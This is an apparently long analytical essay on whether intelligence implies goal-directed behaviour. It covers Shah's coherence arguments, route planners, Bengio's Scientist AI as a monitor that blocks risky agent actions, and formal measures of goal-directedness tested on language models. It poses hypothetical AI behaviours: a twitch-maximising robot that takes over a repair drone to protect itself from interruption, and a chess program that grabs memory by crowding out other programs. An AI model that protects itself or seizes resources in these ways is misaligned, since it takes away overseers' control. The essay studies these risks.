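If this is what we mean by intelligence, then intelligence implies goal-directed behaviour almost by definition. A high-scoring policy collects reward in most simple environments, whatever the reward is for, which it could hardly do without adapting its actions to the circumstances. Each environment supplies the goal, so the agent needn't have one of its own that it keeps across environments, but it does have to pursue whichever goal it is given.

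Legg and Hutter's intelligence score depends only on what an agent does. Suppose there are just two environments, with equal weight. One gives a reward of 1 for pressing a left button, and the other gives a reward of 1 for pressing a right button. An agent that quickly learns which environment it is in scores nearly 1 on average. A brick resting on the left button scores ½, and so does a machine that has worked out which environment it is in but presses left anyway. Legg and Hutter would accept giving the machine and the brick the same score, since they hold that performing well across many environments is all that matters. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, they acknowledge that they expect some researchers to object to their definition.

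Many other definitions of intelligence don't mention goals. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) includes the ability to solve hard problems, to process information properly in a complex environment, and to get better over time. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) discusses Pei Wang's proposal that intelligence is the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Words like "solve", "properly" and "better" still imply a standard of success, but an examiner can apply that standard to a system that isn't trying to meet it.

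Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, separate understanding the environment from agency, which they define as the ability to change the world to achieve goals. They think AI developers have pursued both together because humans have both. Shah also describes intelligence in terms of understanding. An intelligent agent knows how the world would evolve by itself and how to intervene to get different outcomes, but this description doesn't require the agent to use that knowledge.

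Shah would accept a definition of intelligence that includes pursuing goals. Under that definition, he would say that we may not want to build superintelligent AI, because we could build other things that are as useful without the same risks. The disagreement would then be about whether such things are possible.

### Twitching, the letter A and a random policy

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah lists three agents that pursue no goal. Each maximises some utility function over histories, as everything does.

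The first example is a robot that constantly twitches, such as a random number generator wired to a motor. It has no knowledge, and nothing it could observe would change its movements. It doesn't trade, so no one can trick it into a bad trade, though someone could still take its battery.

The second agent always chooses the action whose name starts with "A", so it needs to know what its actions are called but not what they do. Shah says there is no particular way to exploit it, but this isn't obvious. Suppose the agent has a dollar, and I keep asking it for a cent in return for nothing. Its options are "accept" and "refuse", so it accepts every time and has no money left after a hundred requests. Whether I have exploited it depends on whether it wanted the money. The only preference we can see in its behaviour is for actions whose names begin with "A", and each request let it satisfy that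 preference.

One reviewer of the essay thought coherence arguments should include the claim that an agent won't agree to give someone unlimited money for nothing, which does imply that the agent has goals of some kind. Shah replied that this claim isn't a theorem. He might give someone his money because he valued their happiness, or because they shared his aims and would spend it better.

The third agent follows a table that someone made by tossing a coin for every possible history and writing down the results. It has to remember its history to find its place in the table, but it doesn't need to know what its actions will do. If I keep asking it for a cent, it hands one over about half the time, so its dollar lasts about two hundred requests. Shah finds it hard to see this agent or the twitching robot as having any preferences. If they have none, it makes little sense to talk about exploiting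 them.

Shah gives a stronger case in reply to the objection that none of these agents is intelligent, so they don't count against a claim about intelligent ones. Suppose the courier robot has software that accurately predicts when the bridge will be shut, where any sequence of commands would take the robot, and which sequence would get the parcel there by noon. We could open the robot up and read these forecasts, but they never affect how it moves, because its motors are connected to the random number generator. The software can work out how to achieve many outcomes, but the robot doesn't pursue any of them.

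It would be reasonable to call only the forecaster intelligent and treat the robot as its housing. But the forecaster has no goal either, so this would not support the inference from intelligence to goals.

### The table that is larger than the universe

Krueger objects that a random policy needs a table too large to exist. This objection applies to the third agent, because coin tosses have no pattern that would let us compress them.

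But a programmer can get much the same effect with a short program and a secret 256-bit key. At each step, a cryptographic function scrambles the key together with the history so far, and the first bit of the result determines the action. The actions look random to anyone without the key, but the same history always produces the same action. There are only $2^{256}$ keys, whereas an agent that chooses between two actions 300 times has $2^{2^{300}-1}$ possible tables. So Krueger is right about almost all random policies, but some aimless agents are easy to build.

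A limit on program size does not rule out Shah's first two agents, because "twitch" and "choose the action that starts with A" are very short programs.

Krueger hoped for a stronger conclusion, that real, general intelligence requires goal-directed behaviour given the physical limits on computers. He borrowed an analogy from Yudkowsky about an agent that seems to understand mathematics, except that it thinks 2 + 2 = 5. This agent would be harder to build than one without the exception, and Krueger suspected the same is true of agents that are incoherent in other ways. Shah agreed that an AI's beliefs would probably be logically coherent wherever the corresponding human beliefs are, but thought this very different from having a goal. Krueger then suggested that any disagreement between them was about how far a system can depart from goal-directedness before its performance suffers, which we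 can't settle by counting policies.

### A robot that twitches and a robot that wants to twitch

A commenter worried that even the twitching robot could be dangerous. A broken robot can't twitch, so a robot that is trying to twitch as much as possible in future has a reason to protect itself and gain control of resources. Shah replied that his robot isn't trying to do anything. If it breaks down, it stops twitching, and we can say afterwards that it was maximising a utility function that rewarded breaking down at exactly that moment.

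The two robots may behave identically for a long time. Another commenter suggested a utility function for a robot that does care about twitching:

$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \frac{x_t}{3^t},$$

where $x_t$ is 1 if the robot twitches at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. To see why it twitches at every step, replace $\tfrac13$ with a general discount factor $\gamma$. If a twitch now is worth 1, twitching forever from the next step onwards is worth

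$$\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = \tfrac13$ this is ½, so no amount of future twitching can make up for missing a twitch now. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it is 9, so a robot with that discount factor will miss a twitch to oil its motor if the motor is about to seize up.

Now suppose somebody cuts the cable to the motor. The robot can't twitch anyway, so it loses nothing by doing something else. With either discount factor, it will do whatever gets the cable mended soonest. The first commenter imagined it taking over a repair drone, which could then protect the robot against future interruptions. The robot with the random number generator does nothing about the cable.

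The second commenter replied that in the standard mathematical model every action is always available, so nobody can prevent the robot from "taking" the twitch action. If we change the model, we can also change the utility function, for example to reward twitching when possible and otherwise taking the first action in alphabetical order. This is correct, but it only shows again that some utility function fits a robot that always twitches. A capable planner that is given the original sum will still try to mend its cable.

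*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* suggests a way to describe the difference. It accepts that everything maximises some utility function, but argues that something's behaviour will seem goal-directed to you if it is a good idea for you to *model* it as a maximiser. Modelling the planner this way lets you predict repairs, whereas modelling the random number generator this way adds nothing to knowing that it twitches. Formal measures of goal-directedness develop similar ideas.

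People can also mistake their own goals for a machine's. The robot in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* is programmed to find something that appears blue and shoot it with a laser. It would fire even at a blue hologram, which a laser can't damage, and it would never look for a better method. The essay calls it a "behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", though someone watching it might conclude that it wants there to be less blue in the world. If there was a goal, perhaps to stop terrorists in blue uniforms, it belonged to the people who commissioned the robot, and they failed to get it into the code.

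### Route planners and the people who follow them

A forecaster is useless if its forecasts aren't sent anywhere, but people might pay for one that displays them on a screen. Route planners are the most familiar example. A route planner stores a map as a list of junctions and the travel times between them. In the simplest version, it works outwards from the starting point, always extending the quickest partial route it has found, until it reaches the destination. Then it displays the route and stops.

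Shah expects that a system with an explicitly represented utility function will usually be goal-driven, because such a function has to be fairly simple. A route planner has an explicit objective, the lowest travel time, but it scores only routes on a map. Switching it off mid-search doesn't lengthen any of those routes. It will never recommend bribing someone to clear the traffic, because the map doesn't include bribes.

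Shah used Google Maps as an example when discussing whether the ability to plan implies having goals. He said its plans get a human what they want when the human carries them out, yet it has no tendency to acquire resources or protect itself. His critic thought the example irrelevant because Google Maps works only within a model it was given, whereas a generally intelligent system builds its own sophisticated model of the world from relatively little. The critic argued that any good enough model implies that resources are useful for achieving things, and concluded that the usual instrumental goals follow.

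The last step is too quick, because the forecaster inside the twitching robot may also know that money is useful without this changing what the robot does. But the critic is right that the route planner's harmlessness depends on its map. Suppose we ask a planner with a detailed model of the whole world how to get a parcel across a closed border. Some of the plans that work will involve fraud, and unless we have told it to exclude those, it may display one even if it doesn't want anything.

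The critic also thought it made little difference whether a human or the machine carries out the plan. A human who blindly follows a plan too complicated to understand is effectively an extension of the machine, and one who can understand and check the plan might as well let the machine carry it out. Shah found it plausible that AI systems would need to carry out their own plans, but wasn't convinced.

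A driver who follows directions into a river is an extension of the route planner in the critic's sense. If she ignores the directions, though, the planner will at most calculate another route. Her blind obedience makes a bad plan as dangerous as it would be if a machine carried it out, but it doesn't make the planner act to keep her obedient. The critic's argument is therefore a reason to be careful with plans from machines that have no goals, not a reason to think those machines have goals.

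Omohundro warned that a sufficiently powerful chess program would break into other computers. A commenter on Shah's essay observed that chess programs had become superhuman without trying to shut down other processes to free up computing power. Krueger suggested that such a program is either not fully goal-directed or fundamentally limited in its understanding of the world, because it only considers moves within the game.

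Someone else described how a chess program might acquire resources by displacing programs that it doesn't know exist. In this hypothetical example, the program learns which lines of play to explore, and its search sometimes fills the computer's memory. The operating system may respond by killing other programs, which frees memory for the search. The chess program then evaluates positions more accurately and wins more often, so training strengthens its habit of searching widely early in the game. Whether this would happen depends on how the search and the operating system manage memory.

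### Services, text predictors and Scientist AI

Grace cites Drexler as making an argument related to Shah's. Some of the bounded services Drexler proposes already exist, such as machine translation. A translation service takes in a document and returns it in another language, and it gains nothing by still being in operation next week. Drexler proposes that a large enough collection of such services could do everything we might want from a single superintelligent agent. This is much less certain, because somebody or something has to divide a large project into tasks and decide what to do when one fails. If a machine does this for a project that lasts years, the collection as a whole may look like an agent even though none of its parts does.

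Some language models are trained only to predict text, though companies usually train them further before releasing them. At each word of a document, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual one. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11. People wrote the documents before the training began, so the model can reduce its penalty only by predicting better, not by making the text more predictable. This is an important difference from training by reward in an environment that responds to what the system does.

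But most of the text comes from people who have goals. To continue a general's memo, the model has to produce what a general would write, and if somebody connects its output to real orders, the resulting behaviour may pursue a military objective. Bengio and colleagues warn that even a system that only imitates human goals and ways of thinking could outperform humans, since it could communicate faster and run as many copies in parallel. If it also had an ordinary human instinct for self-preservation, it could be a serious danger. The model's apparent goal can have real effects, but it comes from the document and changes if the model continues a pacifist's letter instead.

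Bengio and colleagues want to remove this imitation as well. They propose a system called Scientist AI, which would be trained to explain what it observes rather than to act or to please anyone. Its world model generates theories that could explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. For example, it would estimate the probability that a general is lying instead of writing what he would write. Both parts track their own uncertainty.

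Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI to help human scientists generate hypotheses and design experiments, and to check the actions of AI agents. For example, if people allowed at most a 0.1% chance of serious harm, an agent's proposal to delete some files would be blocked if Scientist AI estimated the chance at 2%. They also hope it could help researchers learn how to build superintelligent AI more safely.

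They don't assume that such a system would automatically have no goals. A forecast can influence its own outcome, as when an election prediction changes how people vote, so a system that benefits from accurate forecasts could in principle learn to make them come true. They propose a training objective that doesn't depend on interactions with the real world. They would also have Scientist AI make some predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect on anything else.

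Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution, giving the correct probabilities, and more computation should bring the system closer to it. That would be an attractive property, but any network that people train will only approximate the best solution. Scientist AI is a research plan and hasn't been tested at the level of capability the plan is about. It is evidence that serious researchers think a useful system can be intelligent without being an agent, but we would learn more from a working system.

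### From goals to a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good at achieving a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. Shah disputes the inference in the opposite direction, from knowledge to goals.

The agent in their proof is a policy that takes in a history and a goal and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the depot, then the harbour", or a choice between several such sequences. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can observe them fully, and it can get from any state to any other. The agent only has to be competent, meaning that for every goal with up to $n$ subgoals, its probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. It doesn't have to satisfy the VNM axioms.

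The proof works by observing which of two incompatible goals the agent chooses. Suppose we want to know how often the courier's bridge is open. We tell the robot to try the bridge 100 times, and let it choose between the goals of finding it open at most $k$ times and finding it open more than $k$ times. It has to announce its choice with its first action. If the bridge is open with probability 0.8, the best choice is "more than $k$" when $k$ is 79 and "at most $k$" when $k$ is 80. By varying $k$ and noting where the robot's choice switches, we can learn the probability without visiting the bridge.

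In general, if $P$ is the true probability that an action in a given state leads to some next state, and $\hat P$ is the estimate we get from the agent's policy, then

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P=0.8$, a perfect agent ($\delta=0$) and 101 subgoals, the error is at most about 0.06. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one ($\delta=0.9$) still reveals the probability to within 0.02 if its goals can have 10,001 subgoals. Even a fairly unreliable agent must know its environment well if it can handle goals with that many subgoals.

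Richens and colleagues tested a version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses two complications that the original theorem leaves out.

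The theorem doesn't cover agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove separately that an optimal policy for such an agent can't be used to recover anything useful about the probabilities, because the same policy can be optimal whatever the probabilities are. So some agents can do well at very short-term goals without knowing much about the world.

"World model" here means an approximation of the probabilities of moving between states. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for many different things, and that even a policy for choosing actions can be seen as implicitly containing a model of the world. Richens and colleagues criticise the good regulator theorem, which people often cite as showing that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. According to them, the theorem shows only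 that the controller has a deterministic policy. A policy that takes the same action in every state would qualify, so a robot that always twitches would count as a model of its surroundings. They also note that we may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function to a policy that acts at random, but this doesn't mean that the policy required any learning.

Richens and colleagues' method can miss knowledge that an agent doesn't use. If we asked the courier with the forecaster and the random number generator to choose between goals, we would learn nothing about the bridge from its twitching, even though the answer is stored inside it. They acknowledge that the method may underestimate what an agent knows, and that examining the agent's internal workings may succeed where the method fails. They also say that the theorem proves only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent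 uses it to plan.

To infer goals from intelligence, we would need the converse, that anything with an accurate world model pursues goals. The forecaster is a counterexample. But Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model is enough to work out a good policy for any well-defined objective, without further experience of the environment. Someone who added an objective and a program that searches for plans to a system like Scientist AI would have most of what they needed to build an agent.

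## Telling goal-directed behaviour from behaviour that merely fits a utility function

To tell whether somebody has turned a forecaster into an agent, we need a test that a goal-seeker passes and a twitching robot fails, even though some utility function fits each of them perfectly. Grace takes Shah to mean by "goal-directed" roughly whatever seems goal-directed to us, such as behaving similarly across situations and accruing resources, as opposed to twitching in order to bring about one exact history of twitches. Several researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness instead of relying on that impression.

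### Predicting by assuming a goal

Most of these attempts start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal that we can treat something as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. He called this the *intentional stance*. The alternative, the *physical stance*, is to predict its behaviour from what it is made of and the laws of physics.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare describing a system by its goals with describing it by its mechanism, using examples adapted from Dennett. If we said that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we would still have to explain why it falls in a parabola, which follows directly from Newton's laws. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program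 that plays Go, is at the other extreme. It plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and helps us predict its moves. So a goal can be the more useful description of a system even if the system doesn't store a goal or make plans.

Shah had suggested something similar in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, which he wrote before his essay on coherence. He saw the worry about AI with slightly wrong goals as a concern about long-term goal-directed behaviour, and wanted to clarify that concept.

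Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* develops the idea by tying goal-directedness to whether a system is best modelled as a maximiser. Such a model might be best because it saves effort. You could work out a chess program's next move by hand from its source code, but it is much quicker to ask what you would do if you wanted to win.

Modelling a system as a maximiser might also be best because it gives a shorter description. One program that predicts the twitching robot just prints "twitch" over and over. Another models the whole world and picks the action that maximises a utility function fitted to the robot's twitching. The second program is longer and predicts no better. Fernandez suggests that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it does so by modelling it as a maximiser. Changing the programming language alters the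 lengths by at most a fixed amount.

Shah replied that this helps to explain our concept of goal-directedness but proves too much as an argument for AI risk. Many people without technical expertise predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops have goals, yet they needn't worry about their laptops taking over the world. This objection is stronger against the version that depends on what the observer knows than against the version about program length, which doesn't change with the observer's expertise. Still, even the program-length version probably counts a mouse as goal-directed. Another commenter thought it should, and said that the more optimising power a system has in our best model of it, the more dangerous it is.

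A third commenter pointed out that we have to work out how a proposed design would behave before we can compare it with a maximiser. By then we could probably tell whether it would deceive us without making the comparison.

### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison of stances into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs and considers two kinds of explanation. A *device* is a rule that gives the system's output, or the probabilities of its outputs, after each history. An *agent* is a utility function plus the assumption that the system usually takes an action that is optimal under that function but sometimes makes mistakes.

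In the most general version, each explanation starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits, so simple explanations count for more. Let $M_d$ be the weighted total of the probabilities that the device explanations gave to the observed behaviour, and let $M_g$ be the same for the agent explanations. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

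We can now see why the indicator utility function, which gives a point for doing whatever the policy does, is no evidence of a goal. Suppose the shortest program for the robot's policy has $\ell$ bits. To describe the indicator function, we need that program plus, say, $c$ bits of instructions for comparing its output with the robot's action. Both explanations predict the behaviour perfectly, so only their lengths matter. If they are the only two candidates,

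$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{2^{-(\ell+c)}}{2^{-\ell} + 2^{-(\ell+c)}} = \frac{1}{1+2^c}.$$

With $c=10$ this is about one in a thousand, and it doesn't change however long we watch. The indicator function contains the whole policy, so it is no shorter to describe than the policy itself, but an ordinary goal can be much shorter. If a full list of the courier's route choices takes 1,000 bits and "get the parcel there by noon" takes 100, the goal's prior weight is $2^{900}$ times that of the list.

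That last comparison unfairly favours the goal because it leaves out the length of the planner that turns the goal into routes. If any program counts as a device, then the planner with the goal built in is a device too. Its description is longer than the goal only by the length of the planner, so the agent explanation can be shorter by at most that fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest weighting devices by their computing time as well as their length, which penalises a device that contains a hidden planner. But then everything may look like an agent, because the computing time for planning is still not counted in agent explanations. To compensate, they suggest doubling the length penalty for utility functions. These adjustments are reasonable, but they are choices, and a borderline case like the thermostat could be classified either way.

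Orseau and colleagues tested a simpler version by steering a triangle along various paths through a small maze with four coloured balloons. The devices in this version reacted only to the square in front of them and to their own last move, while each agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability that each kind of explanation assigned to the path, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

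| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device, narrowly |

A difference of 6.9 means odds of about 940 to 1, so the direct path to a balloon is strong evidence of an agent. The slow path is even stronger evidence, because the balloon was hard to reach and no simple reactive rule predicts the route well. The random path is closest to Shah's twitching robot, and it has a 0.08 probability of coming from an agent. This evidence is weak because neither kind of explanation predicts random moves well.

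On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned back for a different one. Treating the triangle as an agent with a single fixed goal predicted this path worse than treating it as a device (92.1 against 64.5, where lower is better). When Orseau and colleagues let the agent occasionally change goals, its score improved to 30.3. Adding candidate explanations can therefore change whether the triangle is classified as an agent or a device. The candidates did not include a goal of avoiding walls, so the method could not attribute that goal to the triangle that followed the walls, though an observer might.

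### How much a goal improves prediction

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024) also starts from Dennett, but treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is roughly how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it is optimising a given utility function than by guessing at random.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" gives the example of a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be at either end. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves towards it with probability 0.8. We calculate its MEG in four steps.

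The first step is to draw a causal model, a diagram of what affects what. The position of the cheese affects the mouse's move, and the two together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese.

Next we choose a candidate utility function, such as $+1$ for getting the cheese and $-1$ for missing it. A mouse that moves towards the cheese with probability $p$ has expected utility $p-(1-p)=2p-1$. Our mouse has $p=0.8$, so its expected utility is 0.6.

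Then, for each level of expected utility, we find the most random policy that achieves it. This policy represents what we should expect from a mouse if we know how well it does at getting cheese and assume nothing else about it. With a single decision, it has the form

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\beta\,EU(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta\,EU(a')}},$$

where $\beta$ represents how reliably the mouse picks the better action. With $\beta=0$ it moves at random, and as $\beta$ grows it almost always goes for the cheese. To get a probability of 0.8 we need $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta})=0.8$, which gives $\beta=\ln 2$.

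Finally, we find which of these policies best predicts the mouse and subtract the score for guessing. The score is the average logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse actually does. The best predictor is the policy with $p=0.8$, so

$$\text{MEG} = (0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2) - \ln\tfrac12 = -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.$$

With $p=0.9$ instead, the gain would have been only 0.15. If a mouse always goes for the cheese, the best predictor is right every time and scores 0, so the mouse's MEG is $0+0.69=0.69$.

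A mouse that always turns right is the equivalent of the twitching example. It gets the cheese half the time, so a policy that goes towards the cheese with probability $p$ scores $\tfrac12\ln p+\tfrac12\ln(1-p)$. This is highest at $p=\tfrac12$, which is just guessing, so the MEG is 0. We can predict this mouse perfectly without referring to the cheese.

The result depends on the cheese changing sides. If the cheese were always on the right, a mouse that always turns right would score 0.69, the same as a mouse that was pursuing the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behaviour only in the range of situations we measure. They suggest that intervening on the system's surroundings (in this example, moving the cheese) might separate true goals from spurious ones.

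### What MacDermott and colleagues proved

MEG stays the same if we add a constant to the utility function or multiply it by any number except zero. This is what we want, because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. However, the multiplier can be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues think this makes sense if the question is whether the mouse's results could be an accident, and they note that we could put a minus sign on the score of mice that do worse than chance.

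A policy that picks actions uniformly at random scores 0, and one that always takes the uniquely best action gets the maximum, which is the logarithm of the number of available actions, summed over all decisions. Problems with more decisions or more available actions allow higher scores because they give us more opportunities to see evidence of a goal.

A system also scores 0 for any utility function whose value it can't affect. All policies then have the same expected utility, so the only predictor we can use is the most random policy, which is pure guessing. The same reasoning gives 0 for a constant utility function, which fits every policy.

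Another theorem concerns intermediate steps. If a system can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow as towards next week, provided we consider every possible utility function over each. So we don't have to wait until next week to find evidence of a goal about next week.

When we don't know which utility function to test, we can search a class of them and keep the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues did this in a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal area without being blown off a cliff. As they expanded the area from one square to four, the best policy's MEG for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because a larger area is easier to reach and so reaching it is weaker evidence of trying. When they searched for the utility function that best explained each policy, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent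 kept heading for the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed towards those squares in particular.

The search must be limited to a restricted class of utility functions. If utility can depend on the mouse's own moves, we can give $+1$ for turning right, and the mouse that always turns right scores 0.69 again. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if the class is broad enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for goal-directedness towards its own actions. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would therefore tell us little.

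They avoid this by letting us choose variables that exclude the system's actions. This again restricts utility functions from histories to states, and it fails in the same way if the states contain a log of the actions. It can also hide a goal, because the system's score may be misleadingly low if we leave out the variables it is trying to affect. Orseau and colleagues allow utility functions over actions but penalise complicated ones. Both approaches rule out the indicator function only because we have decided in advance which kinds of goal to count.

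We also have to be able to run different policies in the environment, and the calculation may become unmanageable in large environments.

### Is there a fact to measure?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. MacDermott and colleagues' results already answer most of the paper's technical objections.

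Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Every strategy is equally good at getting cheese, so they argue that any agent is goal-directed towards whatever it can't affect. But because the mouse can't affect whether it gets cheese, its MEG is 0 whatever it does. They accept this score but point out that 0 is also the highest available, which makes all behaviours equally goal-directed. However, a mouse that moves at random also scores 0, and the natural reading is that we have no evidence of a goal. A better objection is that a hungry mouse might search every corner of the empty maze, and its MEG for getting the cheese would not reflect this at all.

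They also replace the mouse with a stone that can't move, and agree that the same result may cover this case. Then they replace the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Here they think the answer depends on how we set up the model. The result as worded applies only if the causal diagram has no path from the mouse's move to its utility, and someone might draw one. But the proof works even with such a path, because every policy has the same expected utility, so the score is 0 either way. We could get a positive score only by counting "swallowed from the left" and "swallowed from the right" as different outcomes.

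Their more serious objection is that we can describe a goal at many levels of detail. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it still go for the cheese if it could eat it only tomorrow? MEG can't distinguish between candidate goals that predict the same moves. Experiments could settle some of these questions, for example by offering the mouse a different food. But we could always add another detail to the goal, and no finite set of experiments tests them all. The behaviour of the agent near the cliff was similarly ambiguous, since it fitted "reach the goal area" but fitted "reach the nearest part of it" even better.

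Another objection is that MEG can't handle several agents that reason about each other. Suppose two mice compete for the cheese, and one sees the other walk away from it. The other mouse may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell, and what the first mouse should do depends on which. Each mouse has to reason about the other's reasoning, so the diagram contains loops, which the causal models behind MEG don't allow. Game theorists have ways to handle such cases, but Rajcic and Søgaard note that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. We could treat one mouse as part of the other's environment if its policy were fixed, but not if the two keep adapting to each other. This is a serious problem for measuring goal-directedness in AI systems that deal with people and other AI systems. However, it shows only that the goal is hard to measure, and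 Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure a goal isn't evidence that there is none.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, rather than a property of the system alone. Orseau and colleagues would agree with much of this, since they call their own probability subjective. But a measure can depend on the observer's choices without being arbitrary. Any two observers using the same list of devices and goals would agree that the odds favour explaining the triangle running in circles as a device by more than 200 million to one. Rajcic and Søgaard are also open to using such measures as practical tools, as long as researchers are explicit about the assumptions. They themselves suggest watching how AI systems behave in realistic simulations, which doesn't require anyone to specify the goal.

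### Language models that stack blocks

A capable system that isn't trying and an incapable one that is trying hard can perform equally badly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. Shah is one of the co-authors. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

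$$GD = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of capabilities} - \text{random performance}}.$$

For example, suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two blocks. If random choices would give a height of 15 cm on average, and a model using its full abilities would reach 18 cm but builds a 17 cm tower, its score is $2/3$.

To find out what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues tested it on the parts of the task separately. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the height. The model could take any number of measurements. For an 8 cm block, a typical error is about 0.8 cm with one measurement but under 0.3 cm with the average of nine. Everitt and colleagues first asked the model only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. Then they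 simulated 10,000 towers, choosing blocks by height estimates with errors of that size, and compared these with the towers the model built.

The second task was to divide blocks of known heights into two towers as nearly equal as possible, which requires thought but no measuring. In the third, the model also had to build the towers, while 20% of its actions were replaced by random ones and extracts from Wikipedia sometimes appeared as distractions. The fourth was the same as the third, except that the heights were unknown. Everitt and colleagues ran each model 30 times on every task with three, four and five blocks.

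They tested eight models in March and April 2025: Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo; and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall on the measuring tasks was small enough that it might have been due to chance.

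The clearest failure was that every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. The two GPT-4 models were almost perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but no better than the others when they also had to decide what to build.

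The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model. Encouragement had only a modest effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed well below its estimated abilities.

A low score doesn't show that a model has no goals. Everitt and colleagues test only for the goal in the prompt, and point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, which conflicts with careful measuring. The score can also miss ability that never affects behaviour. The courier whose forecaster has no connection to its motors would do no better than chance on either the whole task or its separate parts, so the formula would give $0/0$. It would also give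 $0/0$ for the stone, although Rajcic and Søgaard hoped that this approach might deal with that case.

All eight models are several generations old by late 2026. The best of them also leave little room for improvement on these tasks, so comparing today's leading models would require harder tasks. Everitt and colleagues tried some models that reason at length before answering, but excluded them because the models often made up the environment's responses.

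### Looking inside a model that walks through a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a newer reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released in 2025. It is the only model evaluated, and it is small compared with the leading systems of 2026.

In one experiment, an AI system was given a text map of a grid with walls and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. It was run ten times on each of 300 grids, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. It made an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. All its moves were optimal in open grids, but only 66.6% were in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. A machine that always turned right would fail this test, because its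 moves wouldn't change with the map.

Arghal and colleagues also added keys to some of the grids. When the model needed a key to open a door, it succeeded in all 100 runs. When they removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suggest it may have learned during training that keys usually matter in games. The goal in the prompt explains most of the model's moves, but other things influence them too.

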